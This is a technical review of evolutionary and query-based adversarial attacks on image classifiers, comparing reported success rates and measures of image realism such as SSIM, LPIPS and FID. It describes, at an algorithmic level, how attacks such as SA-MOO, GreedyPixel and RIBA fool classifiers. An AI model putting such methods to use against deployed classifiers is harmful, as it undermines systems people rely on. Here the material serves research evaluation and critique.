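For larger images, they also tried changing frequencies instead of pixels. A discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of waves, some varying slowly and some rapidly. The attack changes the strength of each wave and converts the block back into pixels. To keep the search small, all the blocks share a few alteration patterns, and each block has one extra variable that selects a pattern or leaves the block unchanged.

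On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this took 848 variables with one pattern, 1,104 with five and 1,424 with ten. These counts are consistent with 784 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, with one selector for each block and 64 wave strengths for each pattern. The direct method needed 5,625 variables even though it changed only brightness, and did so in groups of nine pixels.

With ten patterns, the marks on the altered photograph of a tabby cat were less conspicuous than those left by the direct method. The classifier's top label was "coyote", at 35.2%. The test was fairly strict for an untargeted attack, because Suzuki and colleagues also counted labels such as "Egyptian cat" and "lynx" as correct. But the comparison used only one photograph, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that a small change to the frequencies still alters many pixels at once.

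All the DCT tests were on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has only 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so ten patterns would need 656 variables, compared with 1,024 for changing the brightness of every pixel directly. The reduction would be much smaller than on ImageNet, unless one or two patterns were enough.

### Williams and Li's sparse attack

Williams and Li wanted to change few pixels and to keep the total change small. Their attack, SA-MOO, solves

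$$\text{minimize } \big(L(x+\delta),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le 24, \quad \delta \in \{-1, 0, 1\}$$

where $x$ is now the original image, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $L$ is a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to the error the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, $L$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. For a targeted attack, it is the cross-entropy for the target class, which falls as that class's probability rises.

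Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so a change of −1 in effect sets a value to 0 and a change of +1 sets it to 1. Because the search can't choose smaller changes, it reduces the l2 norm mainly by changing fewer values. Williams and Li therefore don't minimize the number of changed pixels as a separate objective.

The search starts with two candidates, each with 24 randomly chosen pixels. Each of a pixel's three colour values has a 30% chance of staying the same and otherwise changes by −1 or +1. Every generation then has three steps.

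**Crossover** replaces a few of one parent's pixels with pixels that only the other parent changes, along with their colour changes. At the chosen setting, it replaces at most about two of the 24 pixels.

**Mutation** replaces some of the child's pixels with an equal number at random locations, each with a random colour change. At the start of a run, it replaces 40% of the pixels in untargeted attacks, or about ten, and 20% in targeted attacks. Williams and Li found that attacks succeeded more reliably when this share shrank during the run.

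Selection keeps the best two of the two parents and two children according to the priority rule, which ranks successes ahead of failures. Each generation uses two queries, so the 1,000-query budget allows about 500 generations.

Removing crossover left the results essentially unchanged. Williams and Li explain that two parents soon become very similar, after which only mutation can produce anything new. In practice, the attack is close to a random local search that keeps its two best images.

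### Success rates

The attacks used 1,000 correctly classified test images for each CIFAR-10 classifier. Two of the classifiers had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a classifier harder to fool. Another test used a defence that adds random noise to each query. SSIM measures how similar two images are and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Classifier | Untargeted success | Pixels changed | SSIM | Targeted success | Pixels changed | SSIM |
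|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 91.5% | 18.9 | 0.95 | 86.5% | 19.0 | 0.93 |
| Conventional, with noise defence | 85.4% | 17.6 | 0.95 | 83.3% | 18.3 | 0.92 |
| First adversarially trained | 84.4% | 15.0 | 0.95 | 44.2% | 18.4 | 0.93 |
| Second adversarially trained | 76.9% | 15.3 | 0.95 | 39.1% | 18.8 | 0.93 |

In the paper, the captions of both CIFAR-10 tables have their halves swapped. The arrangement above is the only one that fits the paper's discussion, which describes targeted attacks as harder and the noise defence as slightly lowering success.

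Adversarial training roughly halved the success rate of targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks, which only need to cause some wrong label, still fooled the adversarially trained classifiers on about four images in five by changing about 1.5% of the pixels.

It is less clear what counted as a targeted attempt. Williams and Li chose five target classes for each image, which should give 5,000 attempts per classifier. But their attack's success rates are all multiples of 0.1%, and 5,000 attempts would usually give some rates in between. They may have rounded. But if they counted one result per image, the rate could mean success on any of the five targets, which would be considerably easier than hitting a single target.

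They also compared SA-MOO with three white-box attacks, the best of which reached 49.2% and 52.4% on the adversarially trained classifiers in untargeted attacks. The white-box attacks were designed for large query budgets but had to work within a small one, so their results don't show that gradients are useless. One of them, GreedyFool, is supposed to change few pixels but changed about 1,000 of the 1,024, so it evidently wasn't working as intended.

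### An impossible l2 norm

The reported l2 norms can't be right as labelled. If all three colour values of 15 pixels change by the full 1, the l2 norm is

$$\sqrt{15 \times 3 \times 1^2} \approx 6.7$$

Yet the average norm for the first adversarially trained classifier is 8.0 in untargeted attacks. In targeted attacks it exceeds the limit by more, at 11.9 when an average of 18.4 changed pixels allows at most 7.4. Averaging over images can't explain this, because the average norm can't exceed the limit for the average number of pixels.

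The numbers do make sense as squared l2 norms. If a colour value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, pushing it to one end changes it by an average of one-third after squaring. About 70% of the values in the chosen pixels change, so 15 pixels would give

$$15 \times 3 \times 0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 10.5$$

The search favors smaller changes, so an average of 8.0 is plausible, and the true l2 norm would be around 2.8. Squaring doesn't affect which of two images has the smaller change, so the paper's own comparisons mostly still hold, but the figures aren't directly comparable to l2 norms from other papers.

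### What the second objective added

The priority rule uses only the loss until an image fools the classifier. The l2 objective therefore can't help SA-MOO fool the classifier and can only improve images that already do. Its benefit should appear in the number of changed pixels, which starts at about 23 because a few of the 24 chosen pixels aren't changed in any colour.

Williams and Li ran two other searches that help to separate the effects. One replaced the priority rule with ordinary dominance. The other was an adapted version of Sparse-RS, a random search that keeps one candidate at a time, and it used the priority rule too. On the first adversarially trained classifier, the results were:

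| Search | Untargeted success | Pixels changed | Targeted success | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO, priority rule | 84.4% | 15.0 | 44.2% | 18.4 |
| SA-MOO, ordinary dominance | 82.5% | 19.6 | 8.6% | 23.5 |
| Sparse-RS, priority rule | 83.5% | 21.1 | 44.2% | 21.2 |

Ordinary dominance probably did badly on targeted attacks because the search stalled. A child that gets closer to the target class but has a slightly larger l2 norm doesn't dominate its parent. With only two places in the population and no crowding rule to break ties, such a child may well be lost. The 23.5 changed pixels in the last column fit this explanation, since the search started with about that many. Untargeted attacks probably suffered less because they need fewer improvements before the label flips.

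This is strong evidence for putting attack success first when queries are scarce, but weaker evidence against Pareto search in general, because a population of two can hold at most two points on a Pareto front. NSGA-II with 100 candidates and a longer run might do much better on the same images.

Evolution seems to contribute little to SA-MOO's success rate, because Sparse-RS, which searches with one candidate, matched it almost exactly. SA-MOO changed fewer pixels, but Williams and Li tuned its mutation and crossover settings on the first adversarially trained classifier and left Sparse-RS at its original settings, so some of that advantage may come from tuning.

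### One objective or two?

Bartlett and colleagues made the most direct comparison between single-objective and Pareto searches, but they used ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10. They ran each of five search methods ten times on every pairing of 150 photographs and five classifiers, for a total of 37,500 runs. All five methods used differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones.

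The single-objective version, GADE, minimizes the gap between the two highest class probabilities until the label flips, then maximizes the probability of the wrong label. The other four, including versions of NSGA-II and MOEA/D, also minimize the number of changed pixels. Each run had 20 candidates and stopped 20 generations after its first success, or after 600 generations at most.

GADE was the fastest, and its success rate was significantly higher than the others'. The NSGA-II version changed the fewest pixels. MOEA/D matched GADE's median success rate of 100% but changed far more pixels than the others. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) had earlier found the same trade-off between a faster single-objective search and a subtler Pareto search in a test on 50 photographs.

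The attacks are subtle partly because every candidate starts as the original photograph with at most a handful of changed pixels. The search then adds, removes or modifies these changes. GADE's attacks are therefore fairly sparse, even though its objective does not reward sparsity.

A simple clean-up narrowed the gap further. Bartlett and colleagues took a finished adversarial image, picked changed pixels at random and moved each one back toward its original colour for as long as the label stayed wrong. For a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel, they report:

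| Search | Changed pixels before clean-up | After | Clean-up rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADE | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II version | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| NSGA-III version | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA version | 48 | 9 | 102 |
| MOEA/D version | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

After the clean-up, the single-objective attack changed one more pixel than the best Pareto attack. This comparison covers one photograph, but the clean-up also removed pixels for every method across the wider set. The clean-up needs extra queries because the attacker has to check the label after each step. Even so, a quick search for any success followed by a clean-up looks like a serious alternative to a Pareto search. Other attacks apply the same idea through staged fitness functions.

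The size of the gap on CIFAR-10 is unknown. Bartlett and colleagues note that one-pixel attacks work far more often on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, possibly because the images are much smaller. If changing a few pixels is often enough to fool the classifier, there is less perturbation for a second objective to remove.

The attacker may also not need to minimize the change at all. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, take up this argument from an earlier attack called EUPA. They look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes a classifier mislabel many different ImageNet photographs. In the earlier work, a search with a fixed limit on visibility did better than a Pareto search, and the explanation was that making a change even less visible is somewhat unnecessary once it's below the limit. (One sentence in the 2026 paper gives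 the opposite result, but the rest of the paper contradicts it.)

Their own fitness function, which the search maximizes, replaces the fixed limit with a penalty:

$$F(\Delta) = \Gamma(\Delta) - \lambda \max(0,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert - \varepsilon_g)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the universal perturbation, $\Gamma$ measures how often it causes errors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The limit $\varepsilon_g$ falls from 85 to 35 over the run, and the penalty applies only to the part of the norm above this limit. The search can therefore start with a conspicuous pattern but must shrink it gradually, and it does so without keeping a Pareto front.

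In one illustrated run of 64 generations, the pattern became much fainter while the misclassification score rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469. These scores equal 33/64 and 35/64, so the gain may be only two more images in a batch of 64. Most of the errors were already present in the first generation, and the classifier would probably have made some of them on the unaltered photographs. The run shows that a penalty can shrink a perturbation without losing its effect, but it provides little evidence on whether the search made the attack more successful.

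## How good is the reported success rate of over 60 per cent?

In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) write that an earlier genetic attack with several objectives succeeded more than 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. This figure is second-hand, and they don't say which kind of test it came from. For an untargeted attack on an ordinary classifier, 60% would be far below the rates of two attacks from 2019 and 2020. Against one of the best adversarially trained classifiers, it could be about three times the rate of a strong attack from 2026.

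### Where the figure comes from

The attack is MF-GA, which Wu, Luo and colleagues presented in *Genetic Algorithm with Multiple Fitness Functions for Generating Adversarial Examples*, an eight-page paper at the 2021 Congress on Evolutionary Computation. Nesmachnow and Toutouh give it two sentences in their discussion of related work, reporting the rate and adding that the lack of a generative model limited the attacks' realism and generality. They don't specify the classifier, the limit on changes to the image, the query budget, the rival attacks or whether the attack was targeted. They remark that attacks over pixels are often untargeted, but that is only weak evidence about this one.

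Two other papers mention MF-GA even more briefly. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a black-box genetic attack that uses only queries, without a second classifier to guide it. *GenGradAttack* (Agarwal and Pope) includes it among the evolutionary methods that improved the search for perturbations. Neither paper gives a CIFAR-10 figure for it.

None of the three accounts explains what the fitness functions do. "Multi-objective" is Nesmachnow and Toutouh's description, and the title's "multiple fitness functions" could equally describe a staged search. The 60% figure is therefore not evidence for or against Pareto search.

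Second-hand figures can also be wrong. The abstract of Agarwal and Pope's paper gives GenAttack's success rate on MNIST as 100%, but the results table gives 94.25%. GenAttack did reach 100% on one of the paper's ImageNet classifiers, so the abstract may give the figure for the wrong dataset. "Over 60%" could similarly be the best, the worst or the average of several results.

### Counting attempts and successes

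A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, and papers count both in different ways. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 test photographs, of which the classifier labels 900 correctly. The attacker runs a search on each of those 900 and makes 200 candidate images per photograph. For 540 of the photographs, the classifier mislabels 50 of the 200 candidates. For the other 360, it mislabels none. The same attack then has at least three success rates:

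| What counts as an attempt | Successes | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each photograph that the classifier labelled correctly | 540 | 900 | 60% |
| Each test photograph, with the classifier's existing errors as successes | 640 | 1,000 | 64% |
| Each candidate image | 27,000 | 180,000 | 15% |

Most of the attacks discussed so far use the first method. Nesmachnow and Toutouh use the third, at least on MNIST, where their best result is 35% of 1.5 million generated images. Their peak of 75% on CIFAR-10 is probably counted the same way. Their abstract says that their results improve on those in related work, but 75% of candidate images would not be directly comparable with 60% of photographs.

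Repeated runs can change the rate much more. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a simple local search on each photograph from many random seeds, and it ended at different perturbations of different quality. A search can therefore get stuck on one run and succeed on the next. In their main experiment they attacked each photograph 100 times. Suppose each run had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 100 runs would succeed is

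$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

so the same attack would have a success rate of 1% per run and 63% per photograph. It isn't clear how Zarzecki and Arabas combined their runs. Their CIFAR-10 percentages fit one result for each of 77 photographs better than 7,700 separate attempts.

The number of images tested also limits how precise a success rate can be. *Semantic Preserving Adversarial Attack Generation with Autoencoder and Genetic Algorithm* (Wang, Enoch and Kim, 2022) reports 100% success on the first 100 CIFAR-10 images. An attack with a true success rate of 97% would still have about a 5% chance of fooling the classifier on all 100 images in a random sample.

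### Targets, budgets and limits

*GenGradAttack* includes two examples that show how much the choice of target matters. The attack needed 26 queries to make the classifier read a handwritten 2 as a 3, but 42,956 to make it read a 3 as a 7. The success rate on these two examples is 100% with the cap of 100,000 queries that Agarwal and Pope used, but would be 50% with a cap of 10,000. An untargeted attacker avoids most of this difficulty by accepting whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. For this reason, *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022), which presents an untargeted attack, excludes GenAttack as not directly comparable.

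GreedyPixel has a success rate of 60.0% in one test and 100% in others. It changes pixels one at a time, using a surrogate (a second classifier that the attacker controls) to choose the order. Each of a pixel's three colour values can move up or down by the full limit, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and the attack tries all of them on the target classifier. It keeps the best combination if that brings the classifier closer to an error, and it stops at the first wrong label.

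One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 queries. One pass over a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph takes about 401,000. Wang and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries in both cases, which is more than two passes on CIFAR-10 but covers only about 5% of the pixels on ImageNet. These were their results for untargeted attacks on conventionally trained classifiers:

| Dataset | Limit on each value | Success | Average queries |
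|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 100% | 1,997 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 100% | 318 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| ImageNet | None | 99.9% | 980 |

With changes this small, GreedyPixel often has to alter more pixels than the budget allows, which explains the 60.0%. When larger changes are allowed, a few pixels are usually enough and it almost never fails, so the 60.0% doesn't mean that it is a poor attack.

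The attacker's knowledge of the classifier can matter as much. DeCoWA, another attack in the same comparison, makes its adversarial image on a surrogate network and never queries the target during the search. It succeeded on 8.7% of the CIFAR-10 images when the surrogate was a different network from the target, and on 70.5% when the two were the same.

### What current attacks achieve

The test by Krone and colleagues is the most useful recent comparison for an untargeted black-box attack on CIFAR-10. They attacked a conventionally trained ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, on all 9,498 test images that it labelled correctly. They set an l-infinity limit of 8/255 and counted an attack as a failure if it did not succeed within 10,000 queries. The query counts include only successful attacks.

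| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |

SimBA picks a random direction from a fixed set and tries adding it to the image or subtracting it. Square Attack adds coloured squares of various sizes at random. RIBA, the new attack, uses ideas from reinforcement learning. It keeps a mean and a spread for each of the image's 3,072 values and draws a perturbation from them. After each query, it trains a small network to predict how well a perturbation will work, and uses these predictions to adjust the means and spreads. It makes 120 such adjustments per query, so most of its computation doesn't use the classifier.

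RIBA scores a perturbation using the logarithms of the class probabilities, as GenAttack's fitness function does. In a smaller test on 200 images, replacing the logarithms with the raw probabilities raised the average number of queries from 107 to 579 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 99%. This supports the idea that logarithms help by magnifying small early improvements, although RIBA's search method is very different from a genetic algorithm.

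SimBA failed on about 18 images in this test, whereas an attack with a 60% success rate would have failed on about 3,800. SimBA and Square Attack date from 2019 and 2020, so MF-GA's age wouldn't explain such a gap. GenAttack is even older, and it reached 96.5% on the harder targeted task, though with a looser limit of 0.05.

Krone and colleagues also attacked one of the strongest classifiers on a public robustness leaderboard, an adversarially trained model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. With the same limit and query cap, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of 100 random images and needed an average of 1,117 queries when it did. PGD, a standard white-box attack, also reached 18%. The sample is small, so RIBA's true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 27%, but even 27% is less than half of 60%.

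### Genetic search against six other optimizers

These tests don't show whether an attack does badly because it uses a genetic algorithm. Zarzecki and Arabas come closer to an answer by comparing seven optimizers on the same classifier, with the same population size and number of iterations. Four were versions of differential evolution (DE, JADE, SADE and SHADE). The others were a genetic algorithm, the grey wolf optimizer (GWO), which moves candidates toward the best ones found so far, and INFO, which combines candidates through weighted averages. A single run could test up to 250,000 images.

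All seven tried to lower the probability of the correct class, with a penalty of $\alpha$ times the squared l2 norm of the change. The table shows how the genetic algorithm compared with the best of its six rivals on CIFAR-10:

| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Genetic, limit 0.1 | Best rival | Genetic, limit 0.2 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.7% | 28.6% (DE, SADE) | 57.1% | 59.7% (DE) |
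| 0.1 | 61.0% | 59.7% (DE) | 97.4% | 89.6% (SHADE) |
| 1 | 81.8% | 64.9% (GWO) | 92.2% | 79.2% (GWO) |
| 10 | 51.9% | 66.2% (GWO) | 75.3% | 77.9% (GWO) |
| 100 | 33.8% | 64.9% (GWO) | 63.6% | 79.2% (GWO) |

The genetic algorithm came first at both limits when the penalty was moderate, and sixth out of seven when it was heaviest. Some of the leads are tiny; the difference between 61.0% and 59.7% is one photograph out of 77. Still, these results don't suggest that genetic search is generally worse than the alternatives, at least when all use default settings.

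The effect of the penalty is odd, though. At a limit of 0.1, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 more than tripled the genetic algorithm's success rate. A penalty on size should normally make it harder to fool the classifier, because a search without one is free to choose any image that a penalized search could find. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that a moderate penalty pulls the candidates toward changes that are both small and effective. But the average size of the genetic algorithm's successful changes stayed almost the same. Divided by the square root of the number of values, the l2 norm was 0.0565 with no penalty and 0.0568 at $\alpha = 1$. Uniform random noise between −0.1 and +0.1 would give

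$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.0577$$

so the successful changes were about as large as the noise that the search started with. A likelier explanation is that something stopped the unpenalized runs from searching properly, since all their successes were there at the first count. The rows with a penalty are probably a better guide to what the optimizers can do.

In those rows, which differ only in penalty weight, the genetic algorithm's success rate at a limit of 0.1 ranges from 33.8% to 81.8%. Evidently, a genetic attack can score near 60% on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier because one setting was badly chosen. If that explains MF-GA's result, the result would be weak, because 0.1 is more than three times the limit RIBA needed to reach 100%.

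### Several objectives with gradients

Using several objectives doesn't have to lower the success rate either. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *MOS-Attack* that their white-box attack, which optimizes up to eight objectives at once, outperforms single-objective attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Unlike the Pareto attacks over pixels, it sets a fixed l-infinity limit on the size of the change instead of treating size as an objective. Its eight objectives are all loss functions used as proxies for the same goal, a wrong label. The attacker needs proxies because the label is either right or wrong, which gives a gradient method no slope to follow. Each loss function provides a slope, but a function that works well on some images may work badly on others.

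The attack improves a small set of altered images together, usually with fewer images than loss functions. Leaving out a smoothing step, it solves

$$\max_{\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K} \; \min_i \; \max_k \; f_i(\delta_k)$$

where $\delta_1$ to $\delta_K$ are the perturbations and $f_i$ is the $i$-th loss, which rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. The inner maximum takes the best value that any image in the set achieves on each loss. The minimum then picks the loss on which the set as a whole does worst, and the attack works on that one.

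Suppose there are three losses. One image scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 on them, and another scores 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3. The images' worst scores are 0.2 and 0.1. As a set, they get the better score on each loss, which gives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and the set's score is the lowest of these, 0.7. Neither image has to do well on every loss, which suits an attacker who needs only one image in the set to fool the classifier. The smoothing step replaces the maximum and minimum with gradual versions, so that the search doesn't swing back and forth when the weakest loss changes.

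Guo and colleagues call MOS-Attack the first multi-objective adversarial attack framework, but Suzuki's and Deng's groups had published multi-objective attacks years earlier. Their narrower claim, that they were the first to combine many loss functions systematically, is more plausible. MF-GA's "multiple fitness functions" could also be several substitute measures of misclassification, which would make it a forerunner of MOS-Attack rather than a search for small changes to the image. In either case, MF-GA's success rate can't be judged against MOS-Attack's, because MOS-Attack has access to the classifier's gradients.

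### A weak method, a harder task or a different measure?

How good 60% is depends on which of the tests above was closest to the one that Wu and colleagues ran:

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Success rates of other attacks | 60% would be |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ordinary classifier, every value within 8/255 | 99.81% to 100% (Krone and colleagues) | Poor |
| Targeted, ordinary classifier, every value within 0.05 | 96.5% (GenAttack) | Poor |
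| Untargeted, adversarially trained classifier, at most 24 pixels changed | 76.9% to 84.4% (Williams and Li) | Below average |
| Targeted, adversarially trained classifier, at most 24 pixels changed | 39.1% to 44.2% (Williams and Li) | Good |
| Untargeted, strong adversarially trained classifier, every value within 8/255 | 18% (Krone and colleagues) | Excellent |

The table assumes that Wu and colleagues counted photographs. If they counted candidate images, none of these comparisons would hold.

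Most attack papers test ordinary classifiers first, so I'd guess that the 60% is more likely to be a weak result, or an ordinary one under a very tight limit or budget, than a strong result against a well-defended classifier. The second-hand accounts don't rule out any of these explanations, so 60% shouldn't serve as the standard success rate for genetic attacks that work without a generative model. GenAttack's 96.5% is a better choice because its classifier, limit, query cap and way of counting are all known.

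## How can the realism of an attack image be measured?

An attack's success rate measures how often the classifier mislabels the altered images, but not what those images look like. In papers, "realistic" or "imperceptible" may mean any of four things: the image is numerically close to the original, people don't notice the change, the image looks like an unaltered photograph, or people still see the original class (label preservation). An image can have some of these properties without having all of them.

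| Altered picture of a frog | Numerically close | Change goes unnoticed | Looks like a photograph | Still a frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture shifted sideways by one pixel | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| One black pixel turned white | Yes | Probably not | Not quite | Yes |
| The leaf behind the frog turned from green to brown | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A photograph of a truck put in its place | No | No | Yes | No |
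| Faint noise added to a cartoon frog | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Invisibility is the most demanding of the four in practice. If nobody can tell the altered image from the original, people see the same class in both, and the altered image looks as natural as the original. But whether people notice a change depends on whether they can also see the original. The brown leaf is obvious in a side-by-side comparison but unremarkable on its own, and a person checking an attacker's upload normally doesn't have the original.

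*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines success for unrestricted attacks, which have no norm limit, by three conditions. People's most common label must be the same for the altered image as for the original, the classifier must give the altered image a different label, and people's average rating of how modified the image looks must be within a fixed tolerance of their rating for unaltered images. Comparing with the attacker's source images rather than an ideal photograph suits CIFAR-10, where even unaltered images look blurry when enlarged.

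### Norms

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

while turning three pixels from black to white gives $\sqrt{3 \times 3 \times 1^2} = 3.0$. Three white dots on a dark, smooth background are easy to see, but in speckled gravel they could pass for texture. The visibility of the other change depends on its signs. If every value goes up, the picture gets slightly brighter, and few people would notice. Random signs add a faint grain, and signs that alternate in wide bands may leave visible stripes across a plain sky. All three versions have identical l0, l2 and l-infinity norms, because a norm ignores how the changes are arranged.

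The dots are the bigger change here by l2 norm, which is probably right in most pictures. But brightening every pixel by 14/255 gives an l2 norm of about 3.04, slightly more than the dots give, though the dots would probably still be easier to spot.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether people see the same class in images at equal distances from the original. They ran separate tests for the l2 and l-infinity norms, each with about 100 participants. For each test, they made two adversarial versions of 100 CIFAR-10 images, one with a high SSIM to the original and one with a low SSIM. Each participant saw images from only one group and chose among the ten classes.

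| Distance from the original | Accuracy on unaltered images | Altered, high SSIM | Altered, low SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 norm of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity norm of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The l2 distance between an attack image and its original is an unreliable measure of realism. At the same l2 distance, people named the right class 89% or 57% of the time, depending on how the attack arranged the changes to the image. Two slightly rotated and shifted pictures also looked much like their originals, even though their l2 distances from them were large (at least 15.83).

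These limits are loose by current standards. An l-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and a change with an l2 norm of 6, spread evenly, would shift every value by about 28 colour steps. Sharif's group acknowledge that tighter limits might make it impossible to fool people.

Even at 8/255, some attacked images no longer fit their original label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined the 2,629 attacked test images that its best classifier got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right and highly confident. The other 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, so the attack had in effect turned the image into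 a different animal or vehicle.

The people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images. The paper's estimate of 90.46% human accuracy assumes that they would have labelled all of the other 7,371 correctly. But some of their mistakes were not caused by the attack. They made errors on the clean versions too, and the classifier's clean accuracy implies that it got about 630 of these images wrong before any attack. The classifier was also adversarially trained, so an attack has to make more meaningful changes to fool it. Images that fool an ordinary classifier at 8/255 probably keep their labels more often.

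Researchers still use pixel norms partly out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used them, and that half of those papers did so because earlier ones had.

### SSIM

SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time. For a window $x$ in the original and the same window $y$ in the altered image, the usual formula is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2}$$

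where $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two windows. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The image's score is the average over all windows.

Suppose an attack moves each value in a window up or down by 0.05 at random. In a patch of sky with a standard deviation of 0.02, SSIM falls to about 0.40. In a patch of fur with a standard deviation of 0.2, it falls only to about 0.97. This matches what people see, since texture hides noise. Any norm of the change would be the same for both patches. If the attack instead brightens either patch from an average of 0.40 to 0.45, SSIM is about 0.99.

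SSIM is a poor measure of similarity when an object moves or when two images show different things. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.36 between an image of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy. They also measured 0.89 between pictures of different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. The scores of 0.92 to 0.95 for Williams and Li's sparse attacks therefore don't show that people would overlook the 15 to 19 pixels that the attacks changed to extreme colours.

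### LPIPS

People easily notice when a photograph is blurred, but blurring changes its l2 norm little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected about 484,000 human judgments for *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. For each judgment, a person saw a 64-by-64 patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Differences between an image classifier's internal activations predicted these choices much better than SSIM did.

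Their score, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), is 0 for identical images and rises as they diverge:

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \rVert_2^2$$

For each image, the network produces a vector of activations at each position $(h, w)$ in layer $l$, which the method scales to length 1. It subtracts one image's vector from the other's, multiplies each difference by a weight learned from the human judgments, and adds up the squares. It then averages these sums over the layer's $H_l \times W_l$ positions and adds the averages across layers.

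As an example, a layer might have four positions, with two activations at each and all weights equal to 1. If the activations at one position change from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) and the other positions stay the same, the squared differences are 0.04 and 0.36, and the layer adds 0.40/4 = 0.10 to the distance. Four positions is realistic for CIFAR-10, because *AEROBLADE* (2024) computes LPIPS from five layers of the VGG16 network, and the last of them has only 2 × 2 positions for a 32-by-32 image. LPIPS therefore has less detail to compare on CIFAR-10 than on larger photographs.

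Two studies give conflicting results on how well LPIPS matches human judgment. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people an ImageNet photograph and an attacked version of it in random order, for one second each, separated by a quarter-second blank screen, and asked whether the two were the same. Across about 14,000 answers covering seven attacks at three strengths, an attack's average LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different.

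Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including LPIPS and SSIM, with ratings of individual images. No measure had a rank correlation above 0.46 for any of six attacks, and for one attack the highest was 0.10. Averaging explains part of the gap between these results and Laidlaw's, because it removes differences between individual images that a measure has to predict in a per-image test. Fazlija's ratings were also noisy, with only two or three per image for several attacks. The tasks differed too. Laidlaw's participants compared each attacked image with its original, while Fazlija's judged each image alone, so a measure of distance from the original could predict the first kind of judgment but not the second.

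### FID

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, measures how closely a set of images resembles a set of real photographs. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to evaluate image generators. A network called Inception turns each image into a list of features, and the method fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each set:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

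Here $m$ and $m_w$ are the two sets' average features, and $C$ and $C_w$ are tables of how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real photographs. Attacked images with a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A thousand copies of one photograph whose feature equals 5 score 0 + 4 = 4. The copies' FID is eight times worse, although every copy is a real photograph. Conversely, a set with a good score can contain a few ruined images. FID also doesn't use labels, so an attack that makes a frog look like a realistic bird may not raise the score.

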